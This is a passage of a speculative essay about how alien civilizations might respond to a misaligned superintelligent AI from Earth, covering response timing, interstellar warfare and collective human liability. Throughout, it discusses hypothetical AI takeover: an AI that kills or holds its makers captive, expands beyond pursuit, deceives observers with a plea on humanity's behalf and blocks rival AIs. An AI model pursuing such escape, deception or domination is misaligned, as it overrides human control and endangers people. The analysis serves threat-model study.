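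Containment could save the 50 without losing the one, so a universalist power would attack Earth only if it expected milder measures to fail. Once an AI has established itself elsewhere and no longer depends on Earth, destroying Earth would destroy a civilization and save nobody. This motive is therefore most dangerous to humans who have not yet lost control of an AI but look likely to.

Old civilizations may be less violent than this. Baum and colleagues cite Sagan and Newman for the idea that a civilization may have to outgrow aggression to last long enough to explore the Galaxy. They also suggest that rapid growth may be unsustainable on a galactic scale, so that the survivors are mostly slow growers who don't need anyone else's planet. These ideas are reassuring about attacks motivated by greed or conquest, but much less so about an attack to protect others, because slow growers who have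 learned to get along may find fast expansion intolerable.

Baum and colleagues advise humanity to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. They recommend limiting greenhouse gas emissions, which distant observers could notice. They also advise against denying environmental damage in any message to aliens, who may already have seen it and would know that humans were lying.

Borisenko derives a similar policy from self-interest. Any civilization that can settle other stars can also destroy planets, and it cannot control colonies light-years away, so its safety depends on how its neighbours behave, including the ones it founded. Civilizations that defend one another should outlast those that stand alone, so eventually most survivors will belong to a cooperative network. Borisenko argues that this network needs no standing arsenal, because its members can build weapons after a hostile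 neighbour reveals itself. This point comes from Korhonen, whose calculations bear on whether weapons built that late could help.

The network would start by advising newcomers, and would keep force for those who attacked others or let replicating probes loose.

A network like this might not hold together. A member 80 light-years from the trouble could leave the fighting to closer members, and if enough of them do this, nobody fights. The best reply is that an expansion with no natural stopping point will reach the distant member too, and will be stronger when it does. That gives even selfish members a reason to help early, but only against threats that spread. They would have much less reason to act against an AI that mistreated its makers and then stayed at home. Collective defence therefore makes a response to expansion more likely, but adds little to the chance of punishment for other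 offences.

Borisenko also assumes that cooperation wins because it would benefit everyone in the long run. On Earth, cooperation has often failed even when it would have benefited everyone, and the parties didn't have to wait decades for a reply.

### Declining to cooperate

Bostrom's cosmic host has reasons to welcome some AIs more than others, but Bostrom does not say what the host would do about an AI it disliked. He argues that humans should try to make any superintelligence they build a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects the host's norms, cooperates widely and contributes something to the common good. Such an AI may use some of its resources for its own purposes. It may also have a say in what the norms should be, though it does not decide how large a say. The host might value it as a trading partner and as an ally in keeping order. At the extreme, an AI fully aligned with the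 host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist.

Bostrom gives prudential reasons for respecting cosmic norms, but they do not imply that violators would be punished. A dinner guest has a prudential reason to be polite even if the worst that can happen is that nobody invites him again. The consequences of bad conduct could also arrive after a long delay, because an actor beyond the cosmic host's reach today might come within it later, for example by meeting a more advanced civilization.

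Exclusion is the response that best fits this picture. If an AI cannot be relied on to keep agreements, others have no reason to make any with it. Lane's doubts about trade do not rule out this response, because they concern goods and ordinary information. Members of Bostrom's host could also trade through indirect influence, with each doing something in its own region that the other values, so nothing would have to cross the space between them.

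How much an AI would lose from being excluded depends on its goals. A paperclip maximizer that cares about paperclips everywhere would lose the paperclips that distant powers might have made for it in exchange for a favour. An AI that cares only about its own region would lose nothing and would keep everything it had already taken. Exclusion would harm Earth less than any of the violent responses, although humanity's successors could miss out on a great deal if others refused to deal with them too.

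### Why they have not acted already

A hostile established power would have had a very long time to act against life on Earth. Lane cites an estimate that the median potentially habitable planet in the Galaxy is about 2 billion years older than Earth. A civilization from such a planet that cared only about its own safety could have sent probes everywhere and killed off potential rivals before they learned to make tools. Life on Earth has survived even though it has never hidden, so Lane concludes that no ancient civilization has taken the dark forest strategy that far.

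Some kinds of caution are hard to reconcile with this record. Lane quotes US vice president Dick Cheney's 2001 argument that even a 1 per cent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda towards a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. A power that applied this rule to other planets would probably have stopped humans before they developed radio.

The usual reply is that the established power is waiting for humanity to cross a particular threshold. Each of the motives above has such a threshold, and humanity has not reached most of them.

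| Motive | What would trigger a response | Likely first response |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of replicators | Probes that copy themselves without reliable limits | Destroying the probes |
| Removing a rival | A superintelligence about to exist, even one that stays at home | Preventive strike, possibly short of extinction |
| Ruling quietly | A civilization close to matching the ruler's power | Containment |
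| A rule against visible expansion | Signs that humans or their AI will not comply | Persuasion, then force |
| Protecting other civilizations | An expansion likely to destroy others | Preventive strike if nothing milder would work |
| Collective defence | An attack, or replicators on the loose | Advice beforehand, then joint force |
| Good cosmic citizenship | An AI that will not cooperate | Exclusion |

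Earth's long survival is consistent with the threshold reply but does not favour it over the possibility that no one is watching or that no one cares. Suppose someone gives that possibility a 60 per cent chance, and gives 20 per cent each to a power that destroys every living planet it finds and a power that is waiting for a threshold to be crossed. Earth's survival practically eliminates the indiscriminate destroyer, so the other two probabilities rise in proportion, to 75 and 25 per cent. Their ratio does not change, because both possibilities predict the same quiet history up to now. Hanson treats the fact that aliens have not already crushed humanity as a sign that they are reluctant to, but that inference works only if they are already here.

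It is also easy to explain a power's patience by inventing a threshold that humanity has not yet crossed. Destroying life on Earth when it was still microbial would have been easier and safer than confronting a civilization on the verge of superintelligence, so there needs to be a positive reason why a power would let that chance pass. In Lane's account the power wants information, in Hanson's it values something about humans, and the universalists described by Baum and colleagues value civilization itself. A power that had some fear of Earth and no use for it should not have waited. If watchers exist and have been patient, they probably get something from Earth as it is, which gives them a reason to choose the narrowest response that will work. This does not guarantee restraint, because in Lane's account the power gives up what it values once the danger becomes too great.

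Waiting for a threshold is also much harder from a distance. An AI might go from harmless to dangerous within a few years, and a power 100 light-years away would learn of it a century late. To strike before the AI existed, it would have to guess from old signals what humans had since built. So a power that waits for superintelligence itself before acting almost certainly needs something already in or near the Solar System. Powers farther away can wait for the AI's probes to reach them, but by then the AI will have had a long time to grow.

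## Whether a response could arrive and succeed

How long the AI can grow before a response arrives depends on how far away the observers are, how fast the AI spreads and how fast they can respond. A simple calculation gives the AI more time than one might expect.

### How far the AI gets first

Suppose the watchers live *D* light-years from Earth. They see the AI's launch after *D* years, when its light reaches them, and send a force at once. The AI's frontier spreads at speed *v* and the force travels at speed *u*, both as fractions of the speed of light. After *t* years the frontier is *vt* light-years from Earth. The force, which has been under way for *t* − *D* years, is *D* − *u*(*t* − *D*) light-years from Earth. They meet when those two distances are equal, which happens at

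*t* = *D*(1 + *u*) / (*u* + *v*)

Suppose an AI spreads from Earth at half the speed of light, and watchers 1,000 light-years away send a force at nine tenths of the speed of light as soon as they see its launch. The force would meet the AI about 1,357 years after the launch, when the AI was 679 light-years out. A sphere of that radius around the Sun contains a few million stars. If nothing got in its way, the force would reach Earth about 2,111 years after the launch, because the news would take 1,000 years to reach the watchers and the force would take 1,111 years to reach Earth.

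Changing only the AI's speed gives the following.

| AI's speed | Years from launch to meeting | AI's distance from Earth at the meeting (light-years) | Watchers' warning if they stay at home (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,088 | 21 | 99,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,357 | 679 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,056 | 950 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 1,005 | 995 | 10 |

An AI as slow as Ivliev's quiet probes would hardly have left home when the response met it. At nine tenths of light speed, the two sides would meet only 50 light-years from the watchers' home. The last column shows how much time the watchers would have between seeing the launch and meeting the first probes at home, which shrinks to almost nothing as the AI approaches the speed of light. Scott Aaronson's *Once we can see them, it's too late* makes the same point about aliens coming toward us.

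The watchers may not see the launch. Olson assumes the first wave of probes is too thin to observe from a distance, and outsiders notice an expansion only by the large engineering works that follow. If an AI spreading at nine tenths of light speed waited more than 111 years before doing anything conspicuous, its probes would reach watchers 1,000 light-years away before the first visible sign of it.

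The formula also covers only the side of the expansion that faces the watchers. A force flying past Earth to catch the opposite frontier would reach it *D*(1 + *u*) / (*u* − *v*) years after the expansion began. In the first example, that is 4,750 years, when the far frontier is 2,375 light-years from Earth. If the AI travels as fast as its pursuers, they never catch it. So a single power on one side of Earth can block the AI's path toward itself but cannot contain the whole expansion.

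### Whether such speeds are realistic

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilization might launch probes at these speeds in *Eternity in six hours*. Their probe carries a 30-gram replicator, and most of the rest of its mass is fuel for braking at its destination. The amount of fuel depends heavily on the speed and the type of rocket. They settle on 35 tonnes for a fission-powered probe travelling at 50 per cent of light speed, 15 tonnes for a fusion-powered probe at 80 per cent, and 5 kilograms for a probe at 99 per cent that brakes with antimatter.

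In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the energy for the launch comes from the Sun. Machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors, which power the next round of mining. Starting from one square kilometre of solar panels, dismantling the planet takes about 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four. The swarm then needs six hours of sunlight to launch 1.5 billion fusion probes, two for each galaxy they could ever reach. The probes fly straight to their final targets instead of hopping from star to star, so the frontier moves nearly as fast as they do.

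These results depend heavily on the replicator's size. With a 500-tonne replicator, Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit, the six hours become 11,400 years. A grain of dust can also destroy a probe at these speeds, and there is far more dust inside the Galaxy than between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launches toward other galaxies might have to start from staging points outside the Milky Way. For an AI's first few thousand years, half the speed of light is therefore more believable than 99 per cent.

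The example may also overstate the watchers' speed. In *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), Hanson points out that a civilization can expand quickly by sending tiny seeds that grow on local material, but it can't move armies and stockpiles this way. Moving large amounts of useful matter at more than about 2 per cent of light speed might take a prohibitive amount of energy, unless the sender can recover that energy at the other end. At 2 per cent, a heavy force from 1,000 light-years away would meet the half-light-speed AI only 19 light-years from the force's own base, and would need 51,000 years to reach Earth. The watchers could send seeds instead, but the local material would already be in use wherever the AI had arrived first.

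### Watchers who are already here

The watchers could respond much sooner if they already had machines in the Solar System. A radio signal takes about four hours to travel from Earth to Neptune, so a probe anywhere among the planets would detect a launch within hours. It could act before the launch if it recognised the preparations.

A response could arrive and succeed only if the responder had a weapon ready. In *Colder Wars*, an essay on why nuclear-style deterrence would fail in space, Gwern suggests that an attacker could slip into the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and push one of them toward the inner planets. The body would take around 45 years to fall to Earth's orbit on its own. That would be quick enough to punish Earth but too slow to stop an AI that could be ready to leave sooner.

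A local probe also needs authority to act. If it had to ask permission from a home 1,000 light-years away, it would wait 2,000 years for a reply. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a way around this. A civilization that wanted to stop its own dissidents from escaping could not rely on chasing them, because a few fast probes aimed at distant galaxies would be out of reach before anyone knew which way they had gone. Its best plan would be to get everywhere first and leave "police probes" with fixed instructions. The same probes could wait near young civilizations and stop them from launching anything, without needing further orders. Launching the probes takes so few resources that an old civilization might have put them around every star in the Galaxy.

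Apart from watchers like these, only a nearby civilization could respond in time. Even if it noticed the first mining on Mercury and immediately answered with a beam of light, it would have to be within about 15 light-years to hit the Solar System before the collectors were finished. An AI in a hurry could still have sent a few probes before the beam arrived.

### Korhonen's model of an attack

A force that arrives may still fail, and failure could be costly. Korhonen asks what one civilization would have to get right to attack another and escape punishment. There are four requirements. The attacker must have identified everything that matters to the victim's ability to fight. It must hit those targets hard enough. It must destroy the victim's ability to retaliate for good. And no other civilization must be able and willing to attack it in turn. The chance of punishment is the chance that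 at least one of these fails:

*P*(punished) = 1 − [*P*(identified) × *P*(hit) × *P*(destroyed) × *P*(no other civilization responds)]

An attacker who is 95 per cent sure of each factor has an 18.5 per cent chance of being attacked in return. If the attacker is only 90 per cent sure of each, the chance is 34 per cent. Korhonen doubts, for three reasons, that anyone could be even that confident.

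One obstacle to a successful response is that the attacker's information would be out of date. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart, and the information would be at least 400 years old when the attacker's weapons arrived. With 100,000 civilizations, the delay would be nearly 900 years. The target may have changed beyond recognition in that time, and the attacker may have misjudged it to begin with. Korhonen imagines the captain of a sixteenth-century war galleon who approaches a modern seaside resort, sees sailing boats and concludes that the locals are no match for him.

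Another problem is that a handful of survivors in a remote habitat could rebuild and seek revenge, or decide that they would never be safe while the attacker existed. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 survivors growing at 1 per cent a year could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. This is a mistake, because 1 per cent growth would take about 1,420 years and 700 would require 2 per cent, but neither period is long by interstellar standards. Machines would not need a breeding population. If a single surviving probe copied itself every 500 years, the pace of a 1980 design that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, and every copy did the same, there could be a thousand probes in 5,000 years.

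Finally, an unprovoked attack may have witnesses, who would have reason to fear being next. The most likely witnesses are relatives of the victim or of the attacker, living in colonies around other stars. Korhonen notes a trade-off for the attacker, because the victim has centuries to prepare if civilizations are far apart, but more of them could notice the attack if they are close together.

### What is wrong with the model

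Multiplying the four probabilities treats them as independent, and they are not. An attacker that has missed half the victim's bases will probably also fail to destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. When failures tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower. If the attacker has 95 per cent confidence in each factor, that chance is between 5 per cent, if all four failures always coincide, and 20 per cent, if no two ever do. Korhonen's 18.5 per cent is close to the top of that range. At 90 per cent confidence, the range is 10 to 40 per cent.

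The model also treats punishment as certain after any failure. Survivors might prefer to hide, as Korhonen acknowledges, and a witness might do nothing. If only half of all failures led to a counter-attack, the 18.5 per cent figure would fall to about 9 per cent.

The step from these numbers to deterrence is even more doubtful. It relies on a comparison with the Cold War. Korhonen cites work on nuclear strategy in which the ability to hit any ten cities was enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8 per cent of the country's people, so an expected loss of between 1 and 10 per cent of everything a civilization has might deter it too. An 18.5 per cent chance of losing a home planet would then be more than enough. But this works only for civilizations that keep nearly everything on one planet. A power with 1,000 inhabited star systems that was certain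 to lose one of them would lose a tenth of 1 per cent of what it has.

Gwern has another objection to the analogy. Nuclear deterrence works because the victim can identify the attacker. Satellites track missiles from launch, and the isotopes in fallout reveal whose bomb it was. Nobody could trace a rock from the victim's own Kuiper Belt in the same way, and an attacker could even launch one from a third party's system. Gwern concludes that striking first would be advantageous in space. That conclusion is too strong, since a sufficiently cautious attacker would worry about leaving some trace, and telescopes might see the launch. Still, the objection removes much of the reassurance that Korhonen draws from the Cold War, which was also a single contest between two powers that could talk by telephone.

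### Who has to fear a counter-strike

The model applies to any attacker, including an AI from Earth that wiped out a young civilization as it expanded. The AI might be clever enough to leave no survivors, but it would have less control over who was watching. If ten other civilizations could see what it had done and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of responding, the chance of at least one response would be about 40 per cent. With fifty, it would be 92 per cent. Light from the attack would also take time to reach these witnesses, so the AI would have time to prepare.

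If the watchers strike Earth, the roles are reversed, because the survivors are now the AI's many colonies. In the 1,000-light-year example, a strike on Earth lands when the AI is more than 1,000 light-years away on the undefended side. Suppose the watchers are still 95 per cent sure of finding and hitting their targets and of facing no third party, but have only a 5 per cent chance of disabling every colony. The model then gives a 96 per cent chance that the watchers are punished. A misaligned AI might not care what happened to Earth, but it would have learned that somebody was willing to attack its place of origin, and would have good reason to remove that danger.

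Superior strength would free the watchers from this risk only if the worst the AI could do to them were trivial, either because their defences stop nearly everything or because they are so spread out that no attack could reach much of what they have. A smaller advantage is not enough. Korhonen notes that China has relied on being able to hit just a few of an opponent's largest cities, which shows how a much weaker power can hope to deter a stronger one. An attacker the AI could not identify would also be safe, for as long as it stayed unidentified.

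Korhonen allows that a civilization might become practically invulnerable but thinks it would then have no reason to attack anyone, because a victim that could never threaten it is not worth the trouble. This is reasonable if fear is the only motive, but an invulnerable power could still act to enforce a rule or protect its weaker neighbours.

The size of the technology gap depends on how fast the AI matures. Olson assumes that technology reaches its physical limits almost at once by cosmic standards, after which not even an older species can retake a region that someone else has filled. Hanson guesses that civilizations need a few million years to get close to those limits. If Olson is right, the watchers' technological advantage might last centuries, and afterwards they would have only greater numbers and more territory. If Hanson is right, an AI that had been expanding for 1,000 years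 would still be badly outclassed. There is very little evidence to decide between them, though the shorter estimate is more plausible if a superintelligence does its own research.

### Attack and defence between the stars

Even a weaker side can hold out if defending takes fewer resources than attacking. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, a 2023 interview, Sandberg, who co-wrote *Eternity in six hours*, says the balance between attack and defense varies with scale. Attackers do well in Earth orbit because everything is close together. Once people spread out, distance protects them, because a target has time to move before a missile arrives. Better engines could make whole star systems easy to reach again. Over the largest distances, the expansion of the universe separates everyone permanently.

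*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) considers war between two civilizations that each control a galaxy and have three main weapons. Lasers give no warning but have to be aimed at where the target will be when the light arrives. Projectiles close to light speed can steer toward a moving target, but defenders may see them coming. Invasion ships have to brake, and their exhaust is visible to everyone ahead. All three work poorly against a defender that keeps its people and industry in vast numbers of habitats on randomly changing orbits. Millidge concludes that the attacker would lose more in such a war than it could gain, and that even a paperclip maximizer would do better to stay in its own galaxy once all the others were occupied. The defender's advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars.

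Gwern is more pessimistic about defence. If a billion tonnes of ice are heading for New York at half the speed of light, blowing them up only means that a billion tonnes of fragments arrive instead. Millidge answers that defenders only need to deflect the projectile. An object at half light speed and one light-year away needs a sideways push of only about 10 centimetres per second to miss Earth. From one light-day away, it needs 37 metres per second. But a guided projectile can correct its course, and Gwern points out that an asteroid could carry its own lasers to fight off the defenders, since it would only have to survive until impact.

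The physics in Millidge's essay is rough in places. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned review, finds an error of ten orders of magnitude in the essay's treatment of how laser beams spread, though it grants that the main conclusion may survive. A simple estimate for near-infrared light gives a smaller but still large error. Focusing a beam from the Andromeda galaxy onto a spot 600 kilometres wide would take an emitter nearly 100 million kilometres across, whereas Millidge speaks of thousands of kilometres. The problem mostly goes away at shorter range, since an emitter about 1,800 kilometres across could put most of its beam on Earth from 1,000 light-years away.

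Power is not much of an obstacle either. About ten seconds of the Sun's output would boil away the oceans, if Earth absorbed it all. The attacker would have to predict Earth's position 2,000 years ahead to within the distance it travels in a few minutes, which astronomers can already do. In a 2026 discussion of the essay, the podcast host Rob Wiblin stresses that the case for strong defence applies to mature civilizations that have spread out, while humanity is still on one planet with a predictable path. He thinks people could have backups on random orbits around the Solar System within 1,000 years.

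Distant watchers would find it easier to kill the people on Earth than to hurt the AI that had provoked them. A beam from 1,000 light-years away can hit a planet that has kept to its orbit for billions of years, but it will probably miss an AI that moves its equipment around.

Settled stars are also hard to take back. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself against newly arrived seeds with far fewer resources than the invader uses. While a civilization's centre is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped forces after colonists who break the rules. Once progress slows, the frontier moves beyond its reach. The chapter is about human descendants competing with one another in the absence of aliens, but established powers would have the same trouble with an AI that had a long head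 start. However, Hanson adds that weapons that destroy a colony from far away might be practical even where conquest is not.

Easy defence helps the powers contain the AI, because the AI would have as much difficulty pushing into their territory as they would have pushing into its own. However, Hanson worries that civilizations expecting to meet a stranger would have to ship enormous resources to the border in advance, in case the other side had done so, and that most of this effort might be wasted.

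Some weapons might have no defence. Participants in a discussion prompted by the essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* describe a "vulnerable universe hypothesis", which holds that in a galaxy full of independent civilizations, any one of them may be able to release dangers on all the others. The usual example is vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a sufficiently violent experiment might start a bubble of altured physics that grows at the speed of light and destroys whatever it meets. Nobody knows whether this is possible. If it were, a single surviving colony could threaten even the most scattered power, and no advantage in strength would make it safe to attack the AI. The powers would have a strong reason either to act before the first launch or to leave the AI alone. Sandberg observes that the expansion of the universe would keep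 such a bubble from reaching everything, but this would not help anyone in the same galaxy.

### Which watchers could do what

Armed watchers inside the Solar System would be the most dangerous to Earth and the only ones with a good chance of stopping the AI altogether. They could act before it launched anything, while its factories and computers were still in a few known places. Once probes had left for many stars, even these watchers would need help from others farther out.

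An alien power a few hundred or a few thousand light-years away, using the energy output of one star, could devastate Earth but could not undo the expansion. It could stop the AI from expanding toward it, but to contain the AI on every side, it would need allies all around the AI or police probes already in place.

Powers in other galaxies could do little more than defend their own territory. Andromeda is 2.5 million light-years away, so a beam fired from there in response would strike Earth at least five million years after the AI began expanding. In the grabby aliens model, the AI would typically meet aliens hundreds of millions of years after that, and the brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable within about a billion years.

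Some civilizations might see the AI expanding but be unable to hurt Earth or contain the AI, either because they are confined to one planet, as humanity is today, or because they are too far away. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a probe that leaves now at half the speed of light can never reach a galaxy more than about four billion light-years away, because the universe's expansion carries the galaxy away too fast. A civilization that set out only after seeing the launch would have a shorter reach.

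## Why the makers would suffer for what the AI did

Watchers that can hit Earth still have to choose it as their target. By the time they are ready, the AI may have spread to thousands of other stars, and the people on Earth may never have wanted it to leave. The watchers could still harm those people for at least five reasons. They might attack Earth because the AI is using it as a base, because they cannot tell the people from the machine, or because they want to prevent a second AI from coming from Earth. None of these reasons requires blaming anyone. They might also hold humans liable for building the AI recklessly, or punish them to warn other civilizations.

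### Attacks that need no blame

For its first few years, the AI would have nearly all its factories, power supplies and computers on Earth or close by. An attacker would only need to know where they were and that the AI still depended on them. Killing people would not help the attacker, but many would die if they lived near the machinery or relied on it for food and power. The number of deaths would depend mostly on the weapon. A probe already in the Solar System could target single buildings, while a beam from 1,000 light-years away would burn everything on the side of Earth that faced it.

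This reason for attacking Earth weakens as the AI spreads. In the earlier example of watchers 1,000 light-years away, by the time their force arrives the AI's frontier is too far away to be run from Earth, so destroying Earth would have almost no military value.

Watchers might also not realise that the AI and the humans are separate parties. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an economics discussion paper, argues that any advanced civilization humans meet will probably be an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Watchers who reasoned the same way about Earth would take the AI for Earth's civilization and might not look for anyone else. To avoid this mistake, they would have to know that humans still existed and were not giving the AI orders. A telescope could show city lights and oxygen in the atmosphere, but not who was in charge.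 The watchers could not find out reliably by asking, because the AI could write a convincing plea on humanity's behalf.

The watchers gain nothing by killing humans by mistake, so they should want to avoid it if they care at all whether humans are to blame. But they may not care enough to wait until they are sure. Human courts sometimes knowingly punish innocent people because they regard it as necessary. *The Case Against Collective Liability* (2021) describes courts that hold a whole surgical team liable for a sponge left in a patient, or let a landlord evict a family because one member dealt in drugs. But a surgical team can pay damages and carry on working, so wrongly punishing it is far less serious than wrongly attacking a planet.

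Korhonen remarks that interstellar "retaliation is unlikely to be very selective". The context is a species living in several star systems, where one colony's aggression leads to an attack on the others. Korhonen does not argue for the remark separately, but another point in the same paper supports it. A force sent to disarm an enemy needs accurate, recent information about its targets, whereas a force meant only to do as much damage as possible can use information that is centuries old. Distant watchers will usually have old information, so an indiscriminate attack is the one they can be surest of carrying out. Korhonen also doubts that they would be as reluctant to kill another species as their own, given how humans treat dolphins and chimpanzees. Still, attacking Earth would not stop an AI that has already moved elsewhere, so it would appeal mainly to watchers with some other aim.

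Watchers who had just defeated the AI might want to stop the surviving humans from building another. Unlike in the previous cases, harming humans might serve the watchers' purpose. They would have to believe that humans still had the knowledge and industry to build a second AI, and that it would be as bad as the first. An AI still in control of Earth would probably prevent humans from building a rival, so this danger arises mainly after the AI has lost.

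Very patient watchers could persuade themselves to destroy Earth by adding up small risks. If the chance of another runaway AI were 5 per cent in every century, it would be about 40 per cent over 1,000 years and more than 99 per cent over 10,000. Korhonen recounts the same reasoning from the early Cold War. In 1954, a study group for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed starting a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States, arguing that if war was bound to come eventually, an early one would do less damage.

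This argument is weak because it assumes that the risk never falls. A civilization that has barely survived one runaway AI will probably be more careful afterwards. If the 5 per cent chance halved with each century, the total would stay below 10 per cent however long the watchers waited. They could also wreck the chip factories, as in Lane's account of a limited strike, or leave a probe on guard. Killing everyone would make sense only if they thought such measures would fail or were not worth the trouble.

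### Liability for recklessness

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* argues that people racing to build superintelligence are gambling with every living world in their region of the cosmos as well as their own. Nobody on those other worlds agreed to the gamble. But to blame humans for it, the watchers would have to find out who built the AI, what those people knew about the danger and what precautions they took. That is much more than they would need to know to bomb them.

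Greg Bear's novel *Anvil of Stars* (1992) depicts an extreme form of this liability. Self-replicating machines have destroyed Earth, and a small band of human survivors sets out to find the makers and destroy their home system. The law they enforce condemns everyone responsible for or associated with making such machines. Publishers Weekly's review calls the morality of this revenge a "knotty philosophical question".

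Human law has a much milder model. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. The final decision, published as the *Trail smelter case* in UNRIAA, the United Nations' collection of arbitral awards, held Canada responsible for the company's conduct. It ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The injury must be serious, and the complaining state must prove it by "clear and convincing evidence".

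By analogy, all of humanity would be responsible for an AI that one company built, because everyone else let it happen. The award does not specify how careful a state must be, but lawyers have since generally read the duty as requiring reasonable precautions, not a guarantee that they will work. A precedent cited in the award supports this reading. A Swiss canton had complained that a neighbouring canton's shooting range endangered its territory. The federal court halted the shooting but later allowed it to resume with better protection, saying that a demand to remove every danger went too far. If the watchers took this view, makers who had taken all reasonable precautions would not be liable even if their AI escaped.

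The Trail Smelter tribunal also let the smelter keep operating. Canada paid for past damage, and the smelter had to monitor its fumes and cut them when the weather was likely to carry them south. The tribunal rejected a United States claim for further damage after October 1937 for lack of proof. Applied to an AI, this precedent would support a demand for compensation and controls, but not a strike. A strike would also defeat the purpose of compensation by killing the people who owed it. But the arbitration worked because two governments had agreed to it in advance, and Earth has no agreement with the watchers. Earth also has no government that could have stopped every company from building such an AI.

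It is also unclear whose standard of care would count. Bostrom suspects that the cosmic host would dislike delays that made humans much more likely never to build superintelligence. He thinks a worldwide six-month ban is more likely to become permanent than a six-month pause by a leading developer to check its safety measures. A host that wanted superintelligence might therefore approve of the pause and object to the ban, even though many humans would consider the ban more responsible.

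Bostrom compares the makers of a superintelligence to parents, who have reason to raise their children to be good citizens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* cites parents' liability for their young children as an example of holding one person responsible for what another did. This liability makes most sense while the parents can still control the child. A superintelligence that no one can restrain is more like an adult, so the fairest complaint against its makers would be about how they raised it and why they released it.

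The makers' best defence might be that the watchers' own ancestors had taken the same risk. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1968 paper "Collective Responsibility" considers people who all drive home drunk, only one of whom hits someone. The others were just as reckless but luckier. If every advanced civilization had to risk building a superintelligence, the watchers may be like the drivers who hit no one. The Trail Smelter award cites a case in which Missouri asked the US Supreme Court to stop Illinois from polluting a river with sewage. The court refused, partly because Missouri was doing the same to the Mississippi. This defence would not apply to watchers who had reached maturity without taking that risk, or who had never faced the choice.

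### Punishment as a warning

Watchers who did not care what humans deserved might still punish them as a warning to other young civilizations. The warning would work only if those civilizations saw the punishment, understood the reason for it and still had time to change course.

The audience for the attack might be very small. A commenter on the essay about warning aliens suggests that a civilization either destroys itself or grows wiser within only a couple of centuries of building its first radio receivers. Suppose this stage lasts 200 years and a civilization somewhere in the Galaxy enters it every 10,000 years. Light from the attack passes each civilization only once, so the chance that even one is at the right stage to see it is about 2 per cent. The watchers could improve those odds by broadcasting an account of the attack for millions of years, but a made-up account would frighten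 newcomers just as well.

In *Collective Responsibility* (1948), an attack on the whole idea of group guilt, H. D. Lewis also objects that punishing people without regard to what they did mostly reverses the deterrent effect. People come to see the punishment as a natural disaster unconnected with their choices, and may become more likely to offend. If the watchers destroyed careful and careless makers alike, a young civilization would have no reason to be careful. It might even build its AI faster, hoping to defend itself. To give a useful warning, the watchers would have to distinguish careful makers from careless ones, which would require the detailed knowledge that a court needs.

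Lewis accepts that group punishment occasionally works. A teacher who cannot find the culprits may punish the whole class, which can deter the culprits directly or get their classmates to deal with them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes D. J. Levinson's similar proposal to punish groups so that their members identify the guilty. For humanity, this would mean governments watching one another's AI developers, because everyone would suffer for one developer's mistake. But group punishment can only work this way if the class knows that the teacher exists and what the rules are. The encyclopedia also reports that when the US Navy cancels a whole ship's shore leave because of a few sailors, morale suffers and the measure usually fails.

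### Culprits, captives and the dead

How much this matters to humans depends on whether the AI has killed them, keeps them alive but powerless, or is carrying out their wishes.

| Reason for attacking Earth | The AI has killed its makers | The AI keeps them powerless | The AI acts for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth is a base | No people left to hit | People die alongside the machines | People may be helping to run the base |
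| Watchers can't tell people from AI | No people left to confuse with it | Watchers treat captives as the enemy | The two really are on the same side |
| To prevent a second AI | No one left to build it | A risk only once the AI has lost | A risk unless people agree to stop |
| Liability | Anyone at fault is already dead | Some builders may be at fault, most people are not | Strongest grounds for blame |
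| A warning to others | The AI has already provided one | Adds little to what the AI did | Most likely to make sense |

If the AI has killed everyone on Earth, the makers are its victims, and retaliation could destroy only the animals, plants and records it had spared, if any. Watchers might take humanity's side. One comment on the essay about warning aliens imagines a civilization in Andromeda that survives thanks to a message from Earth and avenges the humans who sent it.

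Human captives of the AI would have the most to lose without deserving it. An AI might keep its makers alive for many reasons, such as to look trustworthy to strangers, and they would be living among its machinery when an attack came. Those who built the AI recklessly would still be to blame, even as victims, but they would be a tiny part of the population. About 80 generations would pass in the 2,111 years before the force arrives in the earlier example, so everyone alive by then would have been born under the AI's rule. Watchers who understood this would have to find a way to free people without killing them, or decide that their deaths were acceptable.

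Humans are most to blame when they direct the AI and benefit from what it does, but this is also when alien observers have the most to gain by sparing them. People who control an AI can stop it, and the threat of an attack gives them a reason to. Carrying out the threat would kill the only people who could stop the AI. The threat becomes less useful as the AI spreads, and it is useless if the makers no longer know how to stop it.

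In a real case, a company or a government might control the AI and use it to rule everyone else, so that a few hundred people give the orders and several billion are captives. Whether alien observers would treat both groups alike depends on whether the aliens think a whole species can share the blame.

### Whether a species can share the blame

Lewis thinks it almost self-evident that nobody can be morally responsible for another person's conduct. At the other extreme, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) quotes Karl Jaspers on German guilt after the Second World War. He thought that all people share responsibility for every injustice, and that those who do not do everything they can to prevent a crime are guilty too. On that view, nearly everyone who watched the development of a dangerous AI and carried on as normal would bear some guilt.

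Feinberg takes a position between these two. By the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, he describes four ways in which a group can be liable:

- The whole group answers for what a few members did, even though the others are not at fault. Some clans in Central Asia accept this, because life there is so hard that their members depend on one another.
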